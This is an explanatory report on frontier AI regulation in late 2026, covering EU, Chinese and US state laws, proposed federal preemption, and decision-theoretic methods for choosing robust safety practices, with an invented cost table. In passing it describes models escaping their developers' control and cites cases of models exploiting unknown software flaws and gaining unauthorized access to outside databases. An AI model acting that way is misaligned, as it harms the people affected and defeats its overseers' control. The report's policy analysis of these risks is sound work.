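# Choosing AI safety practices that stay useful while the rules change

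## The rules on frontier AI in December 2026 and why they keep changing

Frontier AI regulation is the body of laws, official codes and company pledges that govern the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Frontier developers are the companies that train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the US. Lawmakers usually use a compute threshold to identify these models, based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in three US states.

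These rules address rare, very large harms more than a chatbot's everyday mistakes. The US state laws define catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, by helping with weapons of mass destruction, by committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without human direction, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The EU's nearest term, systemic risk, is broader and also covers harmful manipulation.

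Most of the regulation requires developers to produce documents. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on how it identifies, measures, limits and accepts severe risks from its models. A model report describes one model's capabilities, its safeguards and the developer's risk assessments. Companies often call it a system card or model card, and the term in California's law is "transparency report". Developers must also report certain incidents to the authorities, such as a death resulting from a loss of control over a model.

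Several bodies make these rules, and none coordinates the others. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, passed the AI Act in 2024. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show they comply with the Act. In the United States, Congress has passed no statute on frontier developers, so the legislatures of California, New York and Illinois have written their own, while the White House acts through executive orders. The Cyberspace Administration of China leads on the Chinese rules. AI companies also make their own pledges.

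In early December 2026 the regimes stand as follows.

| Regime | Who it covers | In force now | What starts in 2027 and 2028 | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Companies that offer such models in the EU, with heavier duties above 10^25 operations (the AI Office can make exceptions in both directions) | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027: the duties reach models that were on the EU market before August 2025 | European Commission, through the AI Office |
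| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | Since August 2025 | No separate date | AI Office, with its powers under the Act |
| California SB 53 | Companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Since 1 January 2026 | From 2027: yearly state summaries of incident reports and a yearly review of the law's definitions | Attorney General; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports |
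| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Not yet | 1 January 2027: the law takes effect | Attorney General; the Department of Financial Services receives reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Not yet | 1 January 2027: incident reports and a disclosure statement on file with the state; 1 January 2028: safety frameworks and yearly independent audits | Attorney General and the state emergency management agency |
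| Chinese regulation | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China | Interim measures on generative AI since August 2023; labelling rules since September 2025 | No later phase in these measures | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other ministries |
| Voluntary commitments | Companies that choose to sign, such as the 16 that joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 | Pledges to publish and follow safety frameworks | No dates | Nobody directly, though California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework |

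The EU rows show that the rules in force can change while the text of the law stays the same. For a year after August 2025, developers had duties under the AI Act, but the Commission could not punish breaches. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing the Code does not exempt a company from these powers, and a company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must show by other means that it complies. The EU has meanwhile postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but has not changed the timetable for general-purpose models.

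The American rules have changed more. The text of the laws, the number of laws and the level of government in charge have all been unsettled since 2024.

### California: a veto, then a lighter law

In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, carried SB 1047 through the California legislature. The bill would have required developers to write a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general could have sued developers over certain harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out large, expensive models whether or not they were used in high-risk settings. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, gives a similar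 reason, that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. The group has an interest in light regulation, but on this point it agrees with the governor's veto message.

Newsom then asked a panel of academics for advice. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2025) circulated a draft report in March 2025 and published the final version in June. Under the report's approach, which later writers call "trust but verify", developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies get the means to check. In July, Wiener rewrote a pending bill, SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, noted that the new text left out the most disputed parts of SB 1047, such as liability for developers, and concentrated on transparency and whistleblower protection. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it has been in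 force since 1 January 2026.

Much of SB 1047 came back in a weaker form in SB 53. The new law replaced the safety protocol with a published safety framework, extended the deadline for most incident reports from 72 hours to 15 days, and kept whistleblower protection. It dropped the shutdown requirement and the audits. A developer that had prepared for SB 1047 by writing a protocol and an incident procedure could have used both under SB 53 with modest edits. California would not have required its contract with an auditor, although Illinois now requires one from 2028.

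Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports that much of SB 53 codifies what the large companies already claimed to do. Their pledges therefore predicted the statute fairly well. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that critics still called the law unduly burdensome, and that Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework."

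Some of the instability is deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should carry out SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. It treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better rules later, not as the last word. The statute provides for a yearly review of its definitions from 2027, so a company that falls outside it today could be covered after an amendment. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, takes a compatible view, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that moves faster than detailed rules can.

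### New York and Illinois follow, with changes

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed California's SB 53. That version went further than SB 53. According to the Carnegie Endowment's description at the time, it would have barred developers from releasing models that pose certain risks, in addition to requiring transparency and reporting. Governor Kathy Hochul waited until December 2025 to sign it, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law.

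The amended RAISE Act covers the same companies and risks as SB 53 and no longer bans risky releases. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) calls the remaining differences minor but meaningful and the convergence overwhelming. Two of the differences matter in daily work. New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, and New York requires more detail in the safety framework. A developer that uses one incident procedure for both states has to meet New York's 72-hour deadline.

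Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in 2026, taking most of it from California but adding a yearly audit by an independent third party. The auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework and issued the required reports. The statute does not direct the auditor to judge whether the models are safe. Illinois also requires a large developer to keep a disclosure statement on file to operate a frontier model in the state.

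*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared state bills through June 2026 and found that the most demanding ones failed while modest ones that resemble industry practice became law. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act fit that finding. The Illinois law fits only in part, because it requires a yearly compliance audit, which few companies had paid for voluntarily. The pattern rests on only three laws passed in under a year, and a serious accident could break it.

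### Congress and the White House try to take over

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. The US Constitution gives valid federal law priority over conflicting state law, and Congress can choose how much room to leave the states. A federal minimum allows stricter state rules, just as states may set a minimum wage above the federal one. A federal-only rule displaces all state rules on its subject, including stricter ones. States can also preempt their own cities' rules. For example, Illinois's SB 315 gives the state exclusive power to regulate frontier models, so Chicago cannot add its own rules.

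In 2025, House Republicans wrote a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. It would have displaced state law without putting anything in its place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to strike the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November Republicans were circulating new language, but Congress did not adopt it either.

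President Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. A court has to find that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, so SB 53 still took effect three weeks after the order.

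The White House returned to Congress in March 2026 with recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would preempt state laws imposing "undue burdens". Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* noted that the document was less sweeping than its reputation because it also asked Congress to preserve some state authority.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any before it. Trump administration officials had dismissed such risks for months, and Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a remarkable change in what they said after the announcement. On 4 June two members of the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence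 Act. Days earlier, the president had signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The draft would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange it included federal duties, which the moratorium had lacked. Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, list transparency, reporting, third-party audits and whistleblower protection among them.

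Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found opposition to the draft among industry, civil society and labor groups. Bullock thought it was the best federal proposal on frontier safety so far, but still worse than nothing as written because it would override so much state law.

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act). Its preemption clause covers only the subjects on which the bill sets federal duties. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three: what developers disclose about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reports. On these, no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers.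 States keep their general laws, their rules for companies that merely use AI, their protections for children and their control over what their own agencies buy. According to a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the narrower preemption clause won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had objected to the June draft.

The clause covers a narrow subject, but that subject is the core of all three state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as its targets. Section 9 may not fully achieve that aim because it does not define "new". A state could argue that an obligation from January 2026 is an old one and survives. The federal duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit would begin a year after enactment, but section 9 has no start date. On a literal reading, California could lose the power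 to enforce its framework rules up to a year before federal ones replaced them.

This bill would require safety frameworks, model reports, yearly compliance audits and incident reports from developers. It would replace three state versions of these duties with one federal version that is stricter in some respects. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the reporting deadline fell from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours in July. Penalties for breaching the transparency and reporting rules could reach $1 million per violation per day, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. State attorneys general who opted in could enforce the federal rules themselves.

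### November 2026: from a single rule to a minimum

The July text is still the only version of the bill that Congress has published, and LegiScan's legislative tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow, according to the copy of her announcement at Targeted News Service. The full text had not appeared as of 29 November. Broadband Breakfast reports that, according to the summary, section 9 would become "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the bill would survive.

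Three other House members took the same position that day. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, published an outline of a separate bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency from frontier developers. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says that it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Maloy's support shows that at least one House Republican does not insist on a single national rule in exchange for backing federal legislation.

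Suppose a state required developers to report every critical incident within 24 hours, while federal law allowed 72. The July clause would void the state's deadline, so developers could plan for 72 hours alone. Under Trahan's November version, the 24-hour deadline would stand, and developers would need a procedure fast enough to meet the strictest state's deadline.

Illinois's audit is a harder case because the federal bill also requires a yearly audit of compliance, so it is unclear whether the Illinois version is "more protective" or merely a duplicate. Until Trahan publishes the text, nobody outside her office can know what test would apply or who would apply it. This uncertainty is a problem for developers, who have to hire auditors well before January 2028.

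Industry objects that a federal minimum would preserve the patchwork of state laws. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, and counted 1,134 state AI bills and 131 enactments that year. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how quickly firms would adopt AI. The figure also has little bearing on frontier developers. The bill count covers all kinds of AI legislation, but only three states have frontier safety laws, and those laws share most of their definitions. The FRONTIER Act would leave nearly all other state laws in place.

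The stronger argument for a single federal rule is that a fourth or a tenth state could pass a law that departs from California's model. Obernolte and his co-sponsors make this argument in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), which presents a uniform standard as the way to prevent a patchwork of state laws. Supporters of a federal minimum can reply that state laws have so far come first and supplied the content of the federal bills, and that a federal-only rule would end this experimentation while Congress is learning from it.

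The elections of November 2026 improve the odds for the federal minimum. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) note that Democrats are set to hold both chambers of Congress in January, and expect the state patchwork to outlast the midterms, with a federal standard and tougher oversight now possible. Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach a vote, so Trahan will negotiate from the majority and Obernolte from the minority. If the present Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it and could change section 9.

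Control of Congress is not enough to pass most bills, which need 60 votes in the Senate and therefore some Republican support. President Trump can also veto a bill he finds too burdensome, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. A bill with a strong federal minimum may therefore pass the House and go no further, and a compromise could bring back some preemption in return for Republican votes. The president could also rely on executive action, as he did in December 2025. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January, two days before the new Congress begins, so developers will already be subject to them when bargaining starts.

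## What makes a safety practice robust to changing rules

A developer preparing for 1 January 2027 has to pay now for procedures, staff and contracts, although Congress may soon replace the laws that prompted them. A safety practice is robust if a developer that adopts it today will have little reason to regret it under any set of rules that might plausibly follow, even if another practice would be cheaper under some of them.

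Work done only to comply with current rules can stop being useful when those rules change. Training lawyers to fill in California's incident form, for example, loses its value if Congress replaces the form. Having engineers who can notice that a model has broken into an outside server remains useful, because the company would want to know about the break-in even if it didn't have to report it.

Adopting the most demanding version of every rule does not make a company's practices robust. The company will comply almost everywhere, but it will also pay for measures whose only purpose was to satisfy one legislature. Flexibility, the ability to change course cheaply, is closer to robustness, and most robust practices have some of it. But flexibility alone is not enough, because a company that has done nothing can easily change course but has no protection in the meantime.

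### Five futures and four tests

To judge a practice, a developer needs a list of the directions the rules could take. Five cover most of the ground.

| Future | What happens | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Separate regimes | Congress passes no frontier law. The EU, China and the US states keep their own rules, and more states may add theirs. | The position in December 2026 |
| US federal minimum | Congress sets national duties, and stricter state laws survive. | Trahan's November summary of the FRONTIER Act |
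| US federal-only rule | Congress sets national duties that displace state laws on the same subjects. | The July text of the FRONTIER Act |
| Government approval of releases | Developers need official permission before they release a new frontier model. | The first RAISE Act, which would have barred some releases |
| Deregulation | Lawmakers repeal the duties, or stop enforcing them, and put nothing in their place. | The moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate struck in July 2025 |

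The futures can happen one after another. Congress could pass a federal-only rule in 2027, then add a government approval requirement after an accident in 2029. A developer therefore cares about how hard a practice is to change, as well as how well it works under one fixed set of rules.

Four tests then apply to each practice:

1. How many regimes ask for it now?
2. Would it reduce risk if no law asked for it?
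3. What would it cost to adapt or drop?
4. What legal exposure does it create? A company that publishes a policy, for example, may have to answer for breaking it.

New York and Illinois took most of the content of their AI safety laws from California's, so the three states' requirements for a safety framework are weaker evidence of lasting demand than they would be if each legislature had reached the idea separately.

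### Choosing without reliable probabilities

The textbook way to choose is to weight each outcome's loss by its probability and pick the option with the lowest average loss. This fails if nobody can supply the probabilities. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases with measurable probabilities and "uncertainty" for the rest (Bui 2017). *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study by Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), describes a harder condition, deep uncertainty, in which the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. AI regulation has all three problems. Nobody has a tested model of what Congress will do, and people who agree on the facts still disagree about how much spending on compliance a small chance of catastrophe justifies.

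The statistician Leonard Savage worked out a way to compare options without probabilities. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, defined the loss from an act as the gap between what the person gets and what the best act would have brought, had the person known the true state of the world. Most later writers call this gap regret, a word Savage avoided as "charged with emotion". For a strategy s in a future f, with outcomes measured as costs C, the formula is:

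regret(s, f) = C(s, f) − the lowest cost that any available strategy would have had in f

Under Savage's minimax rule, a person finds the largest regret that each option could bring and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

Choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss can mean ignoring evidence. Savage objected to this rule with the example of a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another loses 1 unit, whatever its condition. Using it loses 10 if it is defective and gains 1 if it is sound. Someone who looks only at the worst outcome will throw the ladder away even after tests strongly suggest that it is sound, because a small chance of losing 10 remains. Measuring regret instead avoids this problem because discarding a sound ladder also counts as a mistake, of size 2. A developer that planned only for the harshest imaginable regulator would likewise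 never change its plans in response to news from Washington or Brussels.

Savage thought the minimax regret rule "at best a rule of thumb". Someone who followed it strictly would flip a coin to decide whether to take an even-money bet that petrol engines would be obsolete in American cars by 1970, although the bet was plainly bad. The rule ignores how likely each future is, even when people have good grounds for thinking one remote. Savage found it most acceptable when the largest regret of the chosen option is small compared with what the alternatives could bring.

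Lempert and his RAND colleagues kept the regret formula but loosened the rule. They call a strategy robust if its regret stays small across a wide range of futures and by the standards of several parties with different values. Analysts then search for futures in which a candidate strategy fails. The method's main weakness is that the list of futures may be too narrow, so Lempert and his colleagues would rather include an implausible future than leave out one that proves decisive. That is the reason for listing both government approval and deregulation, two opposite extremes.

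They also concede that robustness does not suit everyone. Entrepreneurs willing to risk a lot for great wealth may care more about the few futures with enormous gains than about avoiding regret in the others. Some AI companies' founders may think this way more than their compliance staff do.

Robust strategies are often adaptive, which means that people plan to change them as information arrives. But decision-makers can also use adaptivity to put off hard choices, hoping that time or a successor will deal with them. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) observes that people facing uncertainty often end up doing nothing. A written trigger helps distinguish an adaptive plan from a delay. A developer that says only "We are monitoring developments" has committed to nothing, but it could resolve in December 2026 to sign an auditor by a fixed date in 2027 unless Congress has by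 then displaced Illinois's law.

### When waiting pays

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, makes a precise economic argument for delay using the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building now has an expected net value of $300.

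The owner could instead wait a year and build only if the price rises. This means giving up the first year's sale but avoiding a factory that earns $50 a year. The expected value of this plan in today's money is $386, so the freedom to wait is worth $86.

The result depends on two conditions: the owner cannot recover the $800 after building, and the opportunity will still exist next year. An owner who had to choose between building now and never building should build now. The owner should also build now if the factory costs less than $642, because the sale lost by waiting then outweighs the protection against a low selling price. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) later developed this reasoning into a book-length theory of investment. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) found in simulations that, with reasonable assumptions, a firm should wait until a project's benefits are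 twice its cost.

The theory favours dividing the spending on each safety practice into what the company could recover and what it could not. An incident log in ordinary software costs little to change. Money committed to a long contract for audits in a format that only one state accepts would be harder to recover, as with Pindyck's factory. Staff fall in between, because Pindyck treats the costs of hiring, training and firing as partly irreversible.

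Postponing a safety practice differs from postponing an investment because the company goes without the practice's protection while it waits, and the harm from an accident may be as irreversible as any investment. Lawmakers face the same problem in the evidence dilemma, where they risk acting either too early or too late. Ziosi and colleagues point out that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases, so the danger is no longer hypothetical.

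A developer faces the same dilemma over its own practices. If it commits early to one test for dangerous capabilities, it may build its procedures around a test that measures the wrong thing. If it waits for a settled standard, it may release a dangerous model in the meantime. Practices that produce evidence ease both problems. Savage made the related point that the minimax rule is most appealing when an easily made observation can reduce the largest possible loss. A modest evaluation or a well-kept record of near misses can be such an observation, if managers act on what they learn.

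### How firms have behaved when rules might not last

Climate policy is the closest parallel, because governments have introduced, weakened and repealed carbon prices while companies were deciding what to build. In *When Do Firms Invest Green?*, Dolls, Link and colleagues (2026) presented 830 German manufacturers with five hypothetical green projects each and randomly varied the expected carbon price and the uncertainty around it. Firms facing an expected price of €175 that could vary by 100 percent either way were about as willing to invest as firms facing a guaranteed price of €50. Firms that saw a high risk of policy reversal responded only about half as strongly to higher prices.

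Random assignment makes the effect of uncertainty credible, though the firms spent no real money. Slides from Frankfurt School (2026), a German business school, report that the green share of German firms' actual capital spending fell from 16 percent to 10.4 percent after a court ruling damaged confidence in the government's climate commitments. The firms' other investment held up better. This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but it agrees with the experiment.

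Regulatory uncertainty doesn't stop all investment. Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht (2009), in *Regulatory Uncertainty*, studied companies covering 80 percent of German power generation while the future of the EU's emissions trading scheme was unclear. Many did not postpone investment, some because they wanted to secure scarce resources before competitors did, some because they could build on assets they already had, and some because of outside pressure. AI developers have similar motives, since experienced security staff and evaluators are scarce and customers ask about safety whether or not the law requires safety measures.

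The Australian case is closest to the deregulation future. Australia put a price on carbon in July 2012, the opposition leader promised to repeal it, and the scheme ended in 2014. For *Constraining or enabling green capability development?*, Teeter and Sandberg (2017) interviewed managers at 19 of the covered organizations during the scheme's first months. All of them said political uncertainty limited their investment options. One asked why the organization should look for carbon offsets when "the scheme might get repealed in 18 months' time".

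The organizations differed considerably in what they built. One group concentrated on understanding the law, relied heavily on consultants, and developed nothing that competitors could not copy. A second group added carbon to its accounting systems and found better ways to measure emissions, which in one case cut the carbon bill by 16 to 20 percent. The remaining organizations built carbon into general management, with written procedures for each department and a balanced mix of high-emission and low-emission assets. Teeter and Sandberg count both the accounting and the management systems as valuable capabilities. Their interviews took place before the repeal, so they could not show which capabilities survived it. A lower carbon bill is worth nothing once the carbon price is gone, but a working system for managing emissions could still help an organization comply with another scheme or meet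 a customer's demands.

Overlapping regimes may also make companies cautious. *U.S. corporations' climate change strategies in response to foreign and domestic regulation* found that American firms with experience of both domestic and foreign rules were less likely to adopt emission-reduction plans than firms with experience of only one. Its explanation is that attention and uncertainty push companies towards gestures that signal concern without exposing them to outside accountability. AI developers regulated by the EU, California and New York have the same incentive. However, in a worldwide survey on the climate rules that would follow the Kyoto Protocol, *Strategizing in an Unpredictable Climate* (2011) found that companies that perceived more uncertainty used a wider mix of strategies.

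These findings apply less strongly to AI safety practices. A furnace or a power station takes years to pay for itself, but most safety practices consist of people, software and records, so waiting should usually be less valuable for them.

### Three strategies and an invented example

A developer can answer the uncertainty in three broad ways.

Strategy A is to follow the strictest jurisdiction's rule everywhere. Staff learn one procedure, and the company is ready if other jurisdictions tighten their laws. However, the company also spends the most on measures that may become unnecessary. There is also not always a single strictest rule, since one jurisdiction may require more disclosure and another more confidentiality, and no single document can satisfy both.

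Strategy B is to build a core of practices that most regimes require and add a module for each local demand. The company might keep one set of incident records and attach a separate form and deadline for each authority. If a law changes, the company replaces the affected module. This approach costs money to maintain and depends on judging the core correctly. A core defined only by legal overlap could also omit an important safeguard that no legislature has thought of.

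Strategy C is to do the minimum each law requires and wait. Companies that waited have benefited before, as when California dropped SB 1047's audits. Waiting saves money, and the eventual rules may be better informed. But several deadlines may arrive together, when every other company wants the same few specialists.

These costs are invented, in arbitrary units, to show how the reasoning works. Each cell gives a strategy's cost in one future, with its regret in brackets.

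| Strategy | Separate regimes | Federal minimum | Federal-only rule | Government approval | Deregulation | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: strictest rule | 10 (2) | 10 (3) | 10 (5) | 12 (2) | 10 (7) | 7 |
| B: shared core and modules | 8 (0) | 7 (0) | 6 (1) | 10 (0) | 6 (3) | 3 |
| C: minimum and wait | 13 (5) | 11 (4) | 5 (0) | 14 (4) | 3 (0) | 5 |

In the deregulation column, C is cheapest at 3, so B's regret is 6 − 3 = 3 and A's is 10 − 3 = 7. B's largest regret is smaller than any other option's, so B wins under Savage's rule. The example leaves out Savage's option of choosing by a weighted coin flip, because no company would pick its compliance programme that way.

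A manager who thinks deregulation is likely can check the answer with probabilities. If deregulation has probability p and the other four futures are equally likely, B's expected cost is 7.75(1 − p) + 6p and C's is 10.75(1 − p) + 3p, where 7.75 and 10.75 are their average costs across those four futures. The two are equal at p = 0.5, so C has the lower expected cost only if deregulation is more than 50 percent likely, not merely possible.

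Under Savage's rule, adding a bad strategy can change which of the others wins. Suppose we add a fourth strategy, ignoring every law, which costs 0 under deregulation and 20 in each of the other futures. It is a terrible choice, with a largest regret of 15. But it lowers the best possible cost under deregulation to 0, which raises B's largest regret to 6 while C's stays at 5. C now beats B, although the costs of both are unchanged. Savage compared this to a shopper who switches from chicken to duck on learning that the butcher also has geese. The remedy is to leave out options that no responsible company would consider and to distrust any result that depends on one.

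The table's most serious omission is the harm that a safety practice prevents. It includes only the developer's spending, so C looks excellent under deregulation, when the law protects the public least. Suppose that B prevents h more units of expected damage than C in every future. The break-even probability of deregulation then rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + h/6. With h = 1 it is about 0.67, and with h = 3 C can never have the lower expected cost. Much of that damage would fall on people outside the company, so managers who consider only their own costs will wait too long. This is one reason to score strategies by several parties' values, as Lempert and colleagues recommend.

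The table also leaves out developers' influence on future rules. Lawmakers may write a widespread practice into law, as California did in SB 53, which makes it more likely that companies that adopted the practice early will already comply.

### A real postponement: the EU's Digital Omnibus

The EU has already postponed the AI Act's deadlines for "high-risk" systems while companies were preparing for them. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) gives the original dates as 2 August 2026 for listed uses, such as screening job applicants, and 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, machinery or vehicles. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that would have started the duties when technical standards were ready, or by a final date at the latest. The adopted version instead sets the dates at 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028,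 as Verdantix's *The EU AI Act Omnibus* reports.

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, six days before the first of the old deadlines. Companies therefore spent about eight months knowing that a delay was likely but that the old deadline was still the law.

Preparing early had two costs. The smaller was spending money too soon. At Pindyck's interest rate of 10 percent, a company that spent €1 million 16 months earlier than necessary lost the equivalent of about €120,000, plus whatever it paid to keep its documents current in the meantime. The larger cost was rework. The technical standards for meeting the duties were unfinished, so a company that completed detailed conformity files against the drafts risked doing much of the work twice. An expert quoted in HackerNoon's *EU's AI Omnibus Pivoting From Regulation to Active Deployment* expected clearer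 guidance to make compliance more cost-effective.

The groundwork, which did not depend on the unfinished standards, lasted better. FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself*, relaying the compliance firm AscentAI, lists what companies still have to do: inventory their AI systems, classify each use, identify which rules apply, assign someone to own the work, and follow new guidance. AscentAI profits when companies keep preparing, but the law firm CMS took a similar view of the proposal in *Digital omnibus on AI*, writing that the delays left the obligations and core safeguards unchanged. Verdantix adds that the Act's transparency duties, including those for chatbots and deepfakes, were not delayed, so a company that read the amendment as general relief could miss a deadline still in force.

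Companies that waited did keep their money for another year or more, and they can write their files once, against better standards. Van Eecke and Eastwood (2025), in *European Union's AI Omnibus Proposal Offers 10 Key Changes for Companies*, note that the Act also has a grace period for high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, so a later start gives companies longer to qualify. But these gains depended on a vote the companies did not control. If the amendment had stalled for another week, they would have faced the full duties with no inventory and no time to make one. Companies that had done the groundwork and deferred the conformity files lost little by the delay and would have had a head start without it.

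The EU delayed these duties but did not abolish them, so this case is a mild test. If the rules were abolished entirely, an inventory of AI systems would be useful only for what the company learns from it about its own risks. Australian organizations faced a full repeal in 2014, when the country ended its carbon price and cutting emissions no longer saved them carbon charges.

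## How far the EU, US states and company commitments agree

A developer that wants one core set of practices, with a module for each local demand, has to know what the regimes have in common. Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta did much of this comparison for CSIS, using nine documents: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the commitments companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a transparency proposal that Anthropic published for legislators. The bills are the three that became law, the vetoed SB 1047, and two from Michigan and Massachusetts that had not passed when the study ended in June 2026. The study leaves out China.

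### Four requirements in nine documents

All nine documents require the developer to write a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess its models for dangerous capabilities, and take measures against the risks it finds.

Other practices have less support. Every document except Anthropic's proposal includes security measures, such as protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. All but the RAISE Act and the Seoul commitments include whistleblower protection. Most of the bills and the Code call for risk thresholds, regular reviews of the framework, record-keeping and incident reports. Lawmakers in California and New York included outside evaluation in drafts but later removed it. Few of the documents prohibit developers from releasing a model whose risk is too high, and only SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut a model down completely.

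A tally of nine gives a vetoed bill and a company's proposal the same weight as a statute, so the table below includes only texts that are in force or have a start date, plus the Seoul commitments. The state columns show the duties of developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They follow the statutes, as found in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which gave the RAISE Act its final wording, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The EU columns draw on a side-by-side summary by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, and on the Code's text as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute.

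| Practice | EU AI Act | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety framework | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, in more detail | Yes | Yes |
| Publishing the framework | No | Summary, where needed to manage risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment | Yes | Yes | Under the developer's own framework | Under its own framework | Under its own framework | Yes |
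| Risk mitigation | Yes | Yes | Under its own framework | Under its own framework | Under its own framework | Yes |
| Report on each new model | Technical documentation | To the AI Office | Public | Public | Public | No |
| Protecting model weights | Yes | Yes, to a minimum level | Under its own framework | Under its own framework | Under its own framework | Yes |
| Incident reports to an authority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
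| Whistleblower protection | In a separate EU law | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Outside evaluation of models | Optional | Yes, with exceptions | Developer discloses any use | Developer discloses any use | Developer discloses any use | Optional |
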